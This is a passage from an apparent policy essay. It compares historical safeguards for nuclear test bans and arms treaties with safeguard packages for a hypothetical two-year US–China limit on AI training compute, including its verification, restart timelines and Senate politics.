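The 1963 safeguards rested on President Kennedy's letter to the Senate leaders, which carried political weight but had no legal force. Later administrations could therefore cut readiness for atmospheric tests without asking the senators who had relied on the letter.

In 1990 the Senate included the safeguards in its resolution approving the two treaties that capped underground tests, in the form of a weakly worded declaration. In the text quoted by the Congressional Research Service, safeguards "should be an important ingredient" in decisions on security programmes and spending, but only "consistent with national interests and resources." The declaration also called for continuing underground tests, but it did not have to be repealed before President George H. W. Bush signed the spending law that stopped them two years and a week later.

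President Clinton announced six safeguards in August 1995 and repeated them in 1997, when he sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate. Only one change of wording might have mattered. In 1995 he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials lost confidence in the "safety and reliability" of a critical weapon type. In 1997 this became "safety or reliability," which made it clear that losing confidence in either would be enough.

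In October 1999, Senator Joseph Biden told the Senate that Clinton's safeguards were "merely statements of policy" and could not bind later presidents. He argued that conditions in a resolution of ratification could bind them, and that approving the safeguards as conditions would "lock them in for all time." The amendment he presented for the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, made the six safeguards conditions that "shall be binding upon the President" (Congressional Record, 1999).

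Binding the president does not bind Congress, which controls the money. The House of Representatives takes no part in ratification, and a later Congress can refuse to pay for laboratories that the president has a duty to maintain. It is also hard to see who could successfully sue a president for failing to maintain them. A president who leaves the treaty is also free of its conditions.

Congress had used a simpler method in 1993, when it changed the safeguards through the annual defence authorization act, without a treaty or a two-thirds vote. The act ended the safeguard that kept the country ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, and it gave another safeguard, stockpile stewardship, its legal basis.

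### Promises made for SALT I and New START

The Joint Chiefs also set terms for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced two agreements with the Soviet Union in May 1972. One was a treaty of unlimited duration on missile defences, and the other was an executive agreement that froze certain offensive forces for five years, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. The executive agreement was to go to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each, according to a Department of State document.

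William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, opposed the agreements and described the military's terms to a Senate committee that July. According to Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Chiefs would accept them only with:

- a vigorous research programme;
- modernization of the forces that the agreements still permitted;
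- money for the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine;
- preparations in case the agreements collapsed.

The executive agreement allowed this. Article IV, in the text held by the National Academies, let each side modernize and replace the missiles the agreement covered.

The Chiefs moved quickly on monitoring and had a paper on carrying out their measures three days after the signing. The Department of the Air Force's *Memorandum for Colonel Bradburn* (1972) summarizes the paper, which covered how to notice Soviet interference with American monitoring systems and how to organize the analysis and reporting of evidence on compliance. A week later, Laird told a congressional committee about increases in intelligence resources for verification.

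How well each promise held depended on the programme's budget. The submarine became the Trident, which first entered service in 1981. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and President Reagan revived it four years later. The Chiefs had also doubted that the country would build the missile defences the treaty still allowed, as a speaker for their side recalled in WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*. They had reason to doubt it, because the United States never built the permitted site around Washington and shut down its only other one in 1976. Much of the spending on verification was secret, so it is hard to say whether that promise held.

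Van Cleave found it odd that officials praised the agreements for checking the arms race, yet called them tolerable only if the United States kept modernizing its weapons. He advised senators who supported the agreements to vote "Yes, but…" and to reflect the "but" in later defence budgets.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence, obtained a more personal guarantee. The next agreement would be a treaty that needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and officials considered Jackson the key figure. According to a Department of Defense history, President Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, General Edward Rowny. A sceptic inside the delegation can object to a concession before anyone makes it, whereas a safeguard written afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

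In 2010 much of the bargaining over New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was about money. To win Republican votes, President Obama's administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for warheads and the plants and laboratories that support them. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26. It attached a condition that if Congress gave less than the ten-year plan required, the president had to report how he would make up the shortfall, how it would affect the weapons, and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

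The government soon fell short of the promise. For fiscal 2012 Congress gave about $400 million less than the $7.6 billion Obama had requested. Early in 2012 his administration postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos, one of the main facilities the money was for, and the government never built it. Annual spending later rose well above the plan, and the modernization continued after New START expired in February 2026.

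| Form of promise | When | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's letter | 1963 | Any later president | Underground tests continued until 1992; atmospheric readiness effectively ended in 1975 |
| Military conditions, met through budgets | 1972 | The president or Congress, one programme at a time | Trident went ahead; the B-1 was cancelled and revived |
| Senate declaration | 1990 | Congress, by any later law | Congress stopped the tests in 1992 |
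| Ordinary law | 1993 | Congress, by another law | Stewardship continues |
| Presidential statement | 1995 and 1997 | Any later president | Stewardship continued under the 1993 law |
| Binding condition of ratification | 1999 | A president who left the treaty | Never took effect |
| Condition requiring a report on shortfalls | 2010 | A president who left the treaty | An early shortfall, then large increases |

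### Certification and the right to leave

The sixth safeguard, which had no counterpart in 1963, linked membership of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to a yearly judgement of whether American weapons still worked. The 1999 version set out these steps:

1. By 31 December each year, the secretaries of defense and energy certify to the president whether the weapons are safe and reliable "to a high degree of confidence." They first take advice from the laboratory directors, the commander of the nuclear forces and a joint council of their two departments.
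2. The president sends the certification to Congress within 30 days.
3. If the secretaries cannot certify the weapons, they tell the president in writing whether they think nuclear tests are necessary, and include any minority views.
4. If the president determines that tests are necessary, he must consult the Senate and withdraw from the treaty.

The amendment also declared in advance that a loss of confidence in the weapons would count as an "extraordinary event" that allows a party to leave, so a future president would not have to argue about whether the clause applied. In May 1972, the American SALT delegation had similarly given a formal warning that the lack of a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardize supreme American interests and so become grounds for withdrawal.

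Biden told Senator Edward Kennedy that the 1999 amendment made withdrawal mandatory and was "much stronger than any President wants." This was somewhat exaggerated, because the duty to withdraw begins only when the president decides that tests are necessary. A president who wanted to keep the treaty could respond to bad news by ordering repairs instead.

The sixth safeguard made it easier for cautious experts to support the treaty. The directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote that nobody could guarantee the weapons indefinitely without tests, but they were confident in a fully funded stewardship programme and pointed to the safeguard as a fallback if the programme failed.

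Biden also thought the sixth safeguard would protect funding for stewardship. Witnesses had asked whether Congress would keep paying for it, and Kennedy suggested making the funding mandatory. Biden replied that if the laboratories could not certify the weapons because Congress had failed to pay, the president would have to leave the treaty and test. That threat would give legislators who valued the treaty a reason to fund the programme, but it might tempt those who wanted tests to underfund it.

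Biden doubted that Congress would spend $45 billion over ten years on a substitute for tests if it rejected the ban, but Congress did reject it and then spent more than that. The yearly assessments also continued, and by 2009 the secretaries had delivered 13 since 1996, all of them favourable. The weapons may be sound, or nobody may want to be the first to give an unfavourable assessment. Written minority views help Congress judge which explanation is right.

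The right to leave a treaty is of little use to a country that isn't ready to do what the treaty forbids. The 90 days' notice in the 1963 treaty satisfied the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and in 1965 the United States could have tested as soon as the notice ran out. After the cuts of 1969, it would have had to wait another two to eleven months, depending on the kind of test. If restarting AI work took nine months, the same notice would run out about six months before the work could resume.

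A president might also use a safeguard as a pretext for leaving a treaty. To prevent this, the Congressional Research Service suggested requiring any message of withdrawal to come with a request for specific tests the country could carry out within its stated readiness time. Congress would then vote on both together.

### Why the Senate accepted the safeguards and rejected the treaty

On 12 October 1999 the Senate adopted the binding safeguards by unanimous consent. The next day it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present."

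Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led much of the opposition, told the Senate, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." He had little reason to object, because the safeguards were promises of good laboratories, good intelligence and a way out, which most opponents wanted with or without a treaty.

The dispute was over whether the substitute for testing would work and whether other countries could cheat. One opponent, in a policy statement quoted by International Information Programs, a US government news service, called the methods "yet-to-be-proven" and said they would not be available for a decade. A promise to fund stewardship does not address doubts about whether it can work.

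Military support was not enough to secure ratification either, though it had probably been decisive in 1963. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package." Opponents preferred their own judgement of the technical risks.

The Senate also left itself almost no time to bargain. According to Senator Byron Dorgan, a supporter, the treaty came to the floor with ten days' notice after two years without a hearing on it in the Foreign Relations Committee. Senators agreed to 14 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leader. Clinton's own six safeguards had evidently not won enough votes, and on 8 October he joined the calls for delay. In a statement quoted in *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* (Dannheisser, 1999), he cited the time needed "to craft the necessary safeguards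 to get the necessary votes."

Even John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, tried to avoid a vote because of the message rejection would send abroad. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that the last attempt at a compromise collapsed on 13 October.

More time might not have saved the treaty. It fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds, and all but four Republicans voted against it. An article printed in the Congressional Record (1999) called a two-thirds majority "inconceivable" without Richard Lugar, a Republican respected on arms control who had come out against the treaty. Safeguards can win over a few undecided senators but are much less likely to win over most of a party.

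### Checking whether a government keeps its promises

By 2009 supporters and opponents of the treaty could disagree from the same record about whether the United States had honoured its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service traced much of this disagreement to vague goals. The safeguards lacked details on how to carry them out, so nobody could measure progress. The Service proposed adding specific measures to each safeguard, such as fellowships for young scientists and yearly testimony to Congress.

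A number is useful when it measures something definite, such as a factory's capacity to produce 100 warheads a year. Research is harder to measure because it has no obvious end point and may produce results nobody expected.

Spending is easy to look up but a poor measure of success. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that spending $100 million doesn't guarantee $100 million of value. GAO's 2026 finding of staff shortages after years of rising budgets supports that warning. A fixed budget also means that an unexpected problem with one warhead takes money from everything else.

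Targets also have to change as the technology does, but the nuclear readiness target changed so much, from prompt resumption to a "basic capability," that critics could fairly ask whether it was still a target. Agencies could be allowed to revise AI targets as long as they published the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

A congressional committee may lack the staff and expertise to track dozens of measures across several agencies, so the Congressional Research Service suggested a permanent monitoring office, perhaps inside GAO or at an outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences. GAO would be a sensible choice for AI, since its reports on Fogbank and laboratory staff show that it is willing to publish awkward findings. It would need more people who understand advanced models, and access to intelligence that agencies may be reluctant to share.

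Regular reviews would help too. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who examined the test ban for Clinton after its defeat, recommended that the administration and the Senate review its value every ten years after ratification. That would be much too slow for AI, and a yearly review would make more sense. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

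Detailed measures also give senators more to bargain over. The Congressional Research Service imagined a range of packages. The mildest would contain measures that most senators already accept, while a tougher one would include items that supporters dislike but would accept in exchange for votes. The toughest would be so objectionable to supporters that they would rather lose the treaty. How tough the package has to be depends on the 67th senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority.

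That senator has enormous power, and their demands may not match the treaty's risks. They might care most about a laboratory in their home state, for example. Supporters should therefore decide beforehand which measures they need and which would make the agreement not worth having.

### When a pledge never reaches the Senate

Without an AI treaty, senators have no resolution of ratification to which they could attach conditions. The first official channel on AI, the talks that began in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the change of administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks' reliance on diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical expertise and authority over advanced models.

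The president can act fastest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 a White House body gave developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a later president can usually reverse an executive policy just as fast. Congress could instead approve an executive agreement by joint resolution, as the Nixon administration proposed in 1972, and write the safeguards into the same law.

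If there is no agreement to approve, the best place for safeguards is probably the defence authorization act, which Congress passes almost every year. The 2026 act already had provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A future act could order the intelligence agencies to assess China's AI programme every year, or require a tested plan for using the incident channel.

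An authorization act generally permits spending but doesn't provide the money, which comes from separate appropriations that can be late. In fiscal 2025, the US military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A continuing resolution mostly extends the previous year's funding, so a new safeguard with no budget line would usually get nothing. Congress should create that line early, even if it is small at first.

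A separate line also makes cuts easier to see than they were for atmospheric readiness, which drew on several agencies' budgets.

Required reports cost little, but agencies can treat them as paperwork. The nuclear certification was harder to dismiss because named officials had to answer a definite question by a fixed date, and a bad answer led to a decision. Congress could ask the same of officials responsible for AI safeguards. It could add the New START rule that if funding falls short, the president must explain whether the pledge is still worth keeping. It could also withhold part of an agency's budget until the report arrives.

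Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe important differences:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities or the inputs to development may grow |
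| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

These bills would regulate companies, whereas a safeguard commits the government, but the government can't keep some of its promises without power over companies. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit the "inputs to the development" of advanced models. If those inputs include training compute, the government could use that power to enforce a limit it had agreed with China. Evaluators working inside companies would also stay in practice and see models that the public can't. But Hashim and colleagues mention nothing in the bills that would oblige the government to watch China's programme or prepare to resume restricted work.

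Legal powers also require staff to use them. In comments on a proposal to review advanced models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a rule would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Because there are about five leading laboratories to cover, government testing might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private testing industry, but it would still need enough staff to keep up with every release.

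Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. At the rate of efficiency gains above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about four-fifths over those 18 months. Any numerical threshold in the bill might therefore need revision before the main rules took effect.

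None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had two sponsors in July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

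Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Most will then need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature, so the bargaining will be over the 60th vote instead of the 67th. The dialogue and the incident channel don't need to wait for this. A few paragraphs in a defence act would cover the monitoring, planning and reports they call for.

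### Forms open to China

In China, a treaty would normally go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, for ratification. For a pledge short of a treaty, the government could issue a State Council regulation or include a commitment in a five-year plan, and the Communist Party's leaders could give instructions to officials and the armed forces. A Party instruction may bind officials more tightly than a law, because the Party controls their careers.

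China's leadership can also keep a policy going without a ratified treaty. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it, but says it has observed a testing moratorium ever since. The American accusation that China broke the moratorium in June 2020 shows the weakness of this arrangement, since outsiders can't check China's claim through any Chinese institution they trust.

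China's leaders have less reason than the Joint Chiefs to fear that voters or a new party in power will lose interest, but more reason to fear that bad news won't reach them. An official who reports that a laboratory is short of staff or that a restart plan doesn't work may damage his own career, and no opposition party or independent press will pursue the problem. A Chinese safeguard could therefore be well funded and still fail without the leaders noticing. A confidential inspection team that reported directly to the top leadership would help, provided it was independent of the agencies it inspected.

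It is also unclear which Chinese agency would be responsible. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces among the bodies with a stake in AI. Beijing could start by publicly naming the office that will run its end of the incident channel and giving it a budget. That would help China keep its promise and let American officials know whom to call.

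## A worked package for a US–China limit on AI training

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute for two years. Neither government is close to doing so. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But putting specific numbers on a ban makes it possible to spell out every safeguard and estimate how far a cheater could get before the other side responded.

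### The terms of the ban

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues supplies most of the terms. An Executive Council would run the agreement with the help of a technical body, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could act only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The table shows which terms the two-year ban keeps and which it changes.

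| Term | Draft of November 2025 | Two-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for training new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Same |
| Ceiling for further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Same |
| Runs that need American and Chinese approval | Above 10²² FLOP | Same |
| Declaring chips | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, within 120 days | Same, but the largest sites much sooner |
| Making chips | Monitored, with a possible cap on yearly output | Same |
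| Research | No major advances in general training methods or AI chips | Same |
| Inspecting suspicious sites | Within 24 hours, if both governments approve; at most 20 a year in each country | Same |
| Length | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Two years |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 3 months |
| Chips of a country that leaves | Removed from the country or disabled | Kept |

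Scher and colleagues would consider two years far too short, since they think even five might not be enough to make advanced AI safe. But they expect a limit that binds only the United States and China to fail within a couple of years, as the next-closest developer catches up. Two years is therefore about as long as the two countries could wait before bringing in other countries.

The ban is so short that the 120 days for declaring chips would use up a sixth of it. The draft's commentary suggests a faster schedule, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30.

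The changes to the exit terms are more serious. Under the draft, a country that wants to leave must use its 12 months' notice to help the others certify that it can't build dangerous AI. It has to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later seems to be working towards superintelligence, other countries may sabotage or attack its data centres. These terms make sense if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but they would make a readiness safeguard pointless. A government that wants the option of resuming needs easier terms, so the two-year ban takes its three months' notice from the 1963 treaty and lets a departing country keep its chips.

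Because the council needs consensus to act, China or the United States could block an inspection of a site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the technical body pass everything it learns to both governments, which would also run their own monitoring. A country that receives a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Washington could decide before signing how it would treat a refusal, so officials would not have to argue about it during a crisis.

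### The American package

The package below uses the six safeguards of the 1990s, lettered A to F, and adds a seventh for the security of existing models. It assumes that Congress has put the commitments into law and funded them.

| Safeguard | Commitment | Responsible body | Yearly test | Sign of decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Permitted work | Fund safety research and software defence within the ban | Commerce Department and National Science Foundation | Outside reviewers check whether funded projects make large models cheaper to train | Money moves towards efficiency research |
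| B. Experts and records | Fill a minimum number of government testing posts; keep a few company teams and archives | Commerce Department | Testers look for a hidden flaw in a model; a new team repeats a small training run from the archive | Long vacancies; results that nobody can explain |
| C. Readiness | Be able to begin large training runs two months after an order | Energy Department, with company operators | An announced exercise that stops automatically below 10²² FLOP | The measured time grows, or officials relax the target |
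| D. Checking compliance | Find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents within four months | Director of National Intelligence | One team hides American data centres in a sample and another searches for them | The searchers find fewer sites or take longer |
| E. Wider intelligence | Estimate the state of China's whole AI programme, including unpublished models | Director of National Intelligence | Analysts compare last year's predictions with what happened | Estimates depend mostly on published models |
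| F. Certification and exit | State in writing whether the United States could detect cheating and recover from it | Secretaries of commerce, defence and energy | A signed answer by a fixed date, with minority views | Late answers, or the same wording every year |
| G. Security of models | Protect the strongest existing models from theft | National Security Agency, with the companies | An authorized team tries to steal a model | The team succeeds, or companies postpone the test |

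Because the ban lasts only two years, the first tests should take place within six months. If the government took a year to find out that its restart plan didn't work, it would have only a year left to fix it.

The seventh safeguard has no close counterpart in the 1963 package. Once both countries stop training large models, the American lead would consist mainly of existing models, and a thief could copy the best of them in a day. The ban would also bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres and give the technical body's staff supervised access to training code and data. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

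The second safeguard needs a clarification in the agreement, whose draft forbids teaching or publishing banned research. It is unclear whether an engineer could teach recruits how a company trained its last large model, since the method is old but is also the sort of knowledge the agreement is meant to keep from spreading. The United States should settle this before signing, or it might have to choose between keeping its teams capable and obeying the agreement.

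In an emergency, the technical body's director could also lower the training thresholds or widen the research ban for 30 days without the council's consent. American officials would need a plan for safely stopping previously permitted work and restarting it a month later.

### How long a cheater would have

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when the ban begins. China then cheats and advances at its normal pace, while the United States makes no progress. American agencies need four months to detect the cheating, and the president needs one month to decide what to do. The United States gives three months' notice and then takes two months to restart.

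| | One step after another | Restart during the notice period | Faster detection as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Decision | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Notice | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Further time to restart | 2 months | None | None |
| Total | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| American position | 4 months behind | 2 months behind | Level |

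The United States can save two months by using the notice period to prepare to restart. It could reassemble its teams, reclaim electricity and reinstall equipment without training anything above the ceiling. The agreement would have to permit this explicitly.

The general formula is:

American position = lead − pace × (detection + decision + the longer of notice and restart).

A pace of 1 means secret work advances as fast as China's open work did before the ban. Notice takes three months and restart takes only two, so a faster restart would gain nothing. Cutting a month from detection would save a full month.

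Two months is optimistic because it covers only the preparations needed to begin large training runs. In the earlier example, reclaiming the electricity took six months. That delay would leave the United States five months behind even if it prepared during the notice period.

The draft's 12-month notice period would be far worse for a country that wanted to catch up. Even with the two-month restart, the total would be 17 months, and the United States would be 11 months behind before it could lawfully train again. The two countries could instead agree that either may suspend the ceiling immediately if the other refuses to explain an undeclared cluster. That would reduce the total to seven months and leave the United States one month behind. But a government that just wanted to leave the agreement could then falsely claim to have found an undeclared cluster.

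The fixed end date limits the damage from late cheating. If China started cheating 20 months into the ban, it would gain only four months before the ban expired. The United States would still be two months ahead, provided it was ready to restart on the last day. If China instead cheated from the first day and was never detected, it would finish 18 months ahead at a normal pace, or six months ahead at half that pace.

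### Changing the lead and the pace of secret work

The six-month lead comes from Scher and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about that long before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Later estimates differ:

- Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has varied between 4 and 14 months.
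- The US government's testers at CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago proprietary models had reached the scores of models whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

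The estimates differ partly because they use different models and tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is much newer than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months between downloadable and closed models since January, which suggests that the shorter figure is not just due to chance. None of these comparisons include unreleased models.

The gap also varies by skill. In July, British and American government testers found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, performed well below the latest leading models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A government worried mainly about cyberattacks could therefore have more time than the overall gap implies.

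The next table covers leads of three, six and nine months, with secret work proceeding at either its normal pace or half that pace.

| American lead | Pace of secret work | 10-month response | 8-month response | 6-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Normal | 7 behind | 5 behind | 3 behind |
| 3 months | Half | 2 behind | 1 behind | Level |
| 6 months | Normal | 4 behind | 2 behind | Level |
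| 6 months | Half | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead |
| 9 months | Normal | 1 behind | 1 ahead | 3 ahead |
| 9 months | Half | 4 ahead | 5 ahead | 6 ahead |

If the lead is only three months and China can cheat at full speed, no improvement in monitoring will be enough. Even if the United States detected the violation on the first day, the decision and notice would take four months, and by then it would be a month behind. With a six-month lead, detection could take up to two months. The earlier target of finding a hidden facility within six months would then suffice only if secret work moved at no more than three-fifths of its normal pace.

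Secret work would probably be slower. Freedom Frequency's figures give the United States roughly seven times China's computing capacity, and a hidden project could use only part of China's. It couldn't recruit openly or take many chips from declared data centres without someone noticing. One large training run might still be possible, but researchers also need computing power for the many experiments that come before it.

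On the other hand, catching up is easier than leading. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, despite rules against it. During the ban, American companies would keep selling access to their best existing models, and a cheater could learn from them. It might make up the first six months quickly and slow down only when it had no better model left to copy. Heavy use of AI in research could speed up the cheater's progress further. At one and a half times the normal pace, the eight-month response would leave the United States six months behind.

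A project confined to one or two unremarkable buildings seems to me more likely to run at half the normal pace than at full pace, but nobody has measured this.

The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in capability. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which four months would equal about five points. Yet the four-month gap between downloadable and closed models in 2026 averaged eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading models have probably been improving faster than the longer trend, and falling a few months behind may now matter more than it did in 2024.

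The United States would not necessarily stay behind. It has more computing power than China, and if it advanced a third faster after restarting, it would close a four-month gap in a year. Whether a year is acceptable depends on what the cheater could do with its model in the meantime.

### A lighter package for the Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, on keeping people involved in major military decisions, needs much less. It sets no training limit, and on the narrow reading there is nothing to resume. AsiaOne reports that it also requires "other safeguards" but doesn't name any. The United States could start with six commitments of its own:

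1. The Defense Department publishes a rule that defines a major military operation and states what the person in charge must know, decide and be able to stop.
2. At least once a year, exercise planners slip faulty recommendations into the AI systems that officers use. They report to Congress how many the officers catch.
3. Intelligence agencies assess each year whether Chinese forces are preparing to launch operations without human approval, and how confident they are in the answer.
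4. American forces practise against an opponent whose weapons don't wait for approval.
5. The Defense Department lists the systems that a software change could make fully autonomous, and names the people who may order that change. It tests such changes only in simulation until the two governments agree on which live tests are allowed.
6. The president tells Congress before abandoning the rule, and asks China to agree to give the United States notice of any change to its own.

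The exercise with faulty recommendations is probably the most useful of these. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations in a morning and catches only one of the five that are wrong. If the share of errors that officers catch falls from year to year, the government will know that human control is weakening even though everyone is following the rule.

Monitoring deserves less confidence, and the United States might not learn that China had broken the understanding until the first hours of a war. Practising against fast autonomous weapons is the best protection against such a surprise, and it doesn't violate the understanding on either reading.

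This package could later grow into the full one. Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their ban in stages. In an early stage, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or election systems. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce very large training runs in advance. American agencies could compare those announcements with their own estimates to find out how good their monitoring was before anything important depended on it.

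### China's mirror package

China would want safeguards too, and it starts 6 months behind. If the United States cheated at its normal pace while China made no progress and took ten months to respond, China would end up 16 months behind. With the six-month response, it would still be 12 months behind.

China might detect cheating sooner, because secrets are harder to keep in the United States, but it would have fewer chips to recover with. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the second-tier H200. Bessent said China was ordering few of them while it built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind."

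The draft would make it hard for China to close the American lead in AI chips. It bans research on making the chips faster or more efficient, and on better ways to manufacture them. Both governments would have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment. By the Joint Chiefs' first criterion, China would be accepting an American lead that it could not overcome under the agreement. China would probably ask to keep making and improving chips until they matched those the United States already had, and Washington would see that as a way to prepare to break the ban.

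The mirror package might look like this:

| Safeguard | What China might promise itself | How Washington might see it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Permitted work | Fund AI for industry and medicine, and increase production of existing chips | Computing power for a later race |
| B. Experts and records | Keep leading engineers together in state-backed laboratories | The staff of a secret project |
| C. Readiness | Be able to restart in its largest data centres within two months | A planned breakout |
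| D. Checking compliance | Watch American data centres, company filings and staff movements | Espionage |
| E. Wider intelligence | Follow American models, chips and export controls | What China does already |
| F. Certification and exit | Review each year whether American companies are complying and export controls have tightened | A pretext for leaving over trade |
| G. Security of models | Protect unpublished models and chip designs | Concealment |

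Most of the American commitments would look equally suspicious to Beijing. The two governments could reduce this suspicion by exchanging summaries of their packages when they sign. The summaries would include the number of retained teams, the intended restart time and the dates of exercises, but each government would keep its intelligence methods secret.

China has already hinted at some conditions. Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television published a post that many people took as a statement of Beijing's terms, according to the Center for American Progress. The post called for distinguishing real security threats from technological competition. It also said that the United States must first show that any rules would bind American companies, and it suggested outside audits.

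The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the hacking of another company, Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. This assessment seems generous, because a two-year ban signed in early 2027 would be almost half over before the audits began, and one state's audits would not show whether the federal government was running a secret project.

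Beijing does have a reason to accept some disadvantage. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American company in a hurry more than one from a Chinese laboratory, and that widespread chaos could threaten the party's rule. A ban would reduce that danger even if it left China behind.

### Whether two packages leave the limit worth having

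The ban exists to gain time, so it matters how much of that time the safeguards would lose. Monitoring and wider intelligence should make the ban last longer, because a cheater who expects to be caught early has less to gain. Safety research makes the time more useful. Readiness is the difficult safeguard, because it lets both countries end the ban quickly.

Readiness does protect against a sudden open break. Suppose China prepared in secret, then openly began large training runs. The United States would see this at once, take a month to decide and two more to restart, and so lose three months of its six-month lead. If restarting took six months instead of two, the United States would lose seven months and fall one month behind. Readiness would help China in the same way if the United States broke the ban. A surprise break therefore gains less when both sides are ready, though each side also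 needs less time to organize one.

The two countries could keep most of this protection while restarting more slowly. If the restart took three months instead of two, the response to secret cheating would take no longer, because the notice period already lasts three months. After a sudden open break, the United States would lose one more month but still be two months ahead. Keeping the fast links between chips under seal could hold both countries to the slower restart.

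To avoid a hardware overhang, both countries would also have to freeze the total number of chips, or at least cap production as the draft allows. If China insisted on catching up in chips, the United States could offer it a fixed quota in exchange for access to the factories. The United States would lose some of its hardware advantage but would know much more about what remained.

Scher and colleagues would still object to readiness itself. They want a country that leaves the agreement to need a long time to build superintelligence, and they discuss switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips. If they are right about the danger, it matters little who is ahead. An American restart after Chinese cheating would create a second project that could kill everyone, and a faster restart would leave less time to find another way to stop the first.

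That objection is strong if both governments share the fear behind it. In that case, they could sign the original draft and would have little use for a readiness safeguard. But governments that see AI mainly as a source of power will not agree to give up their chips if they leave, and without safeguards they would probably not accept a ban.

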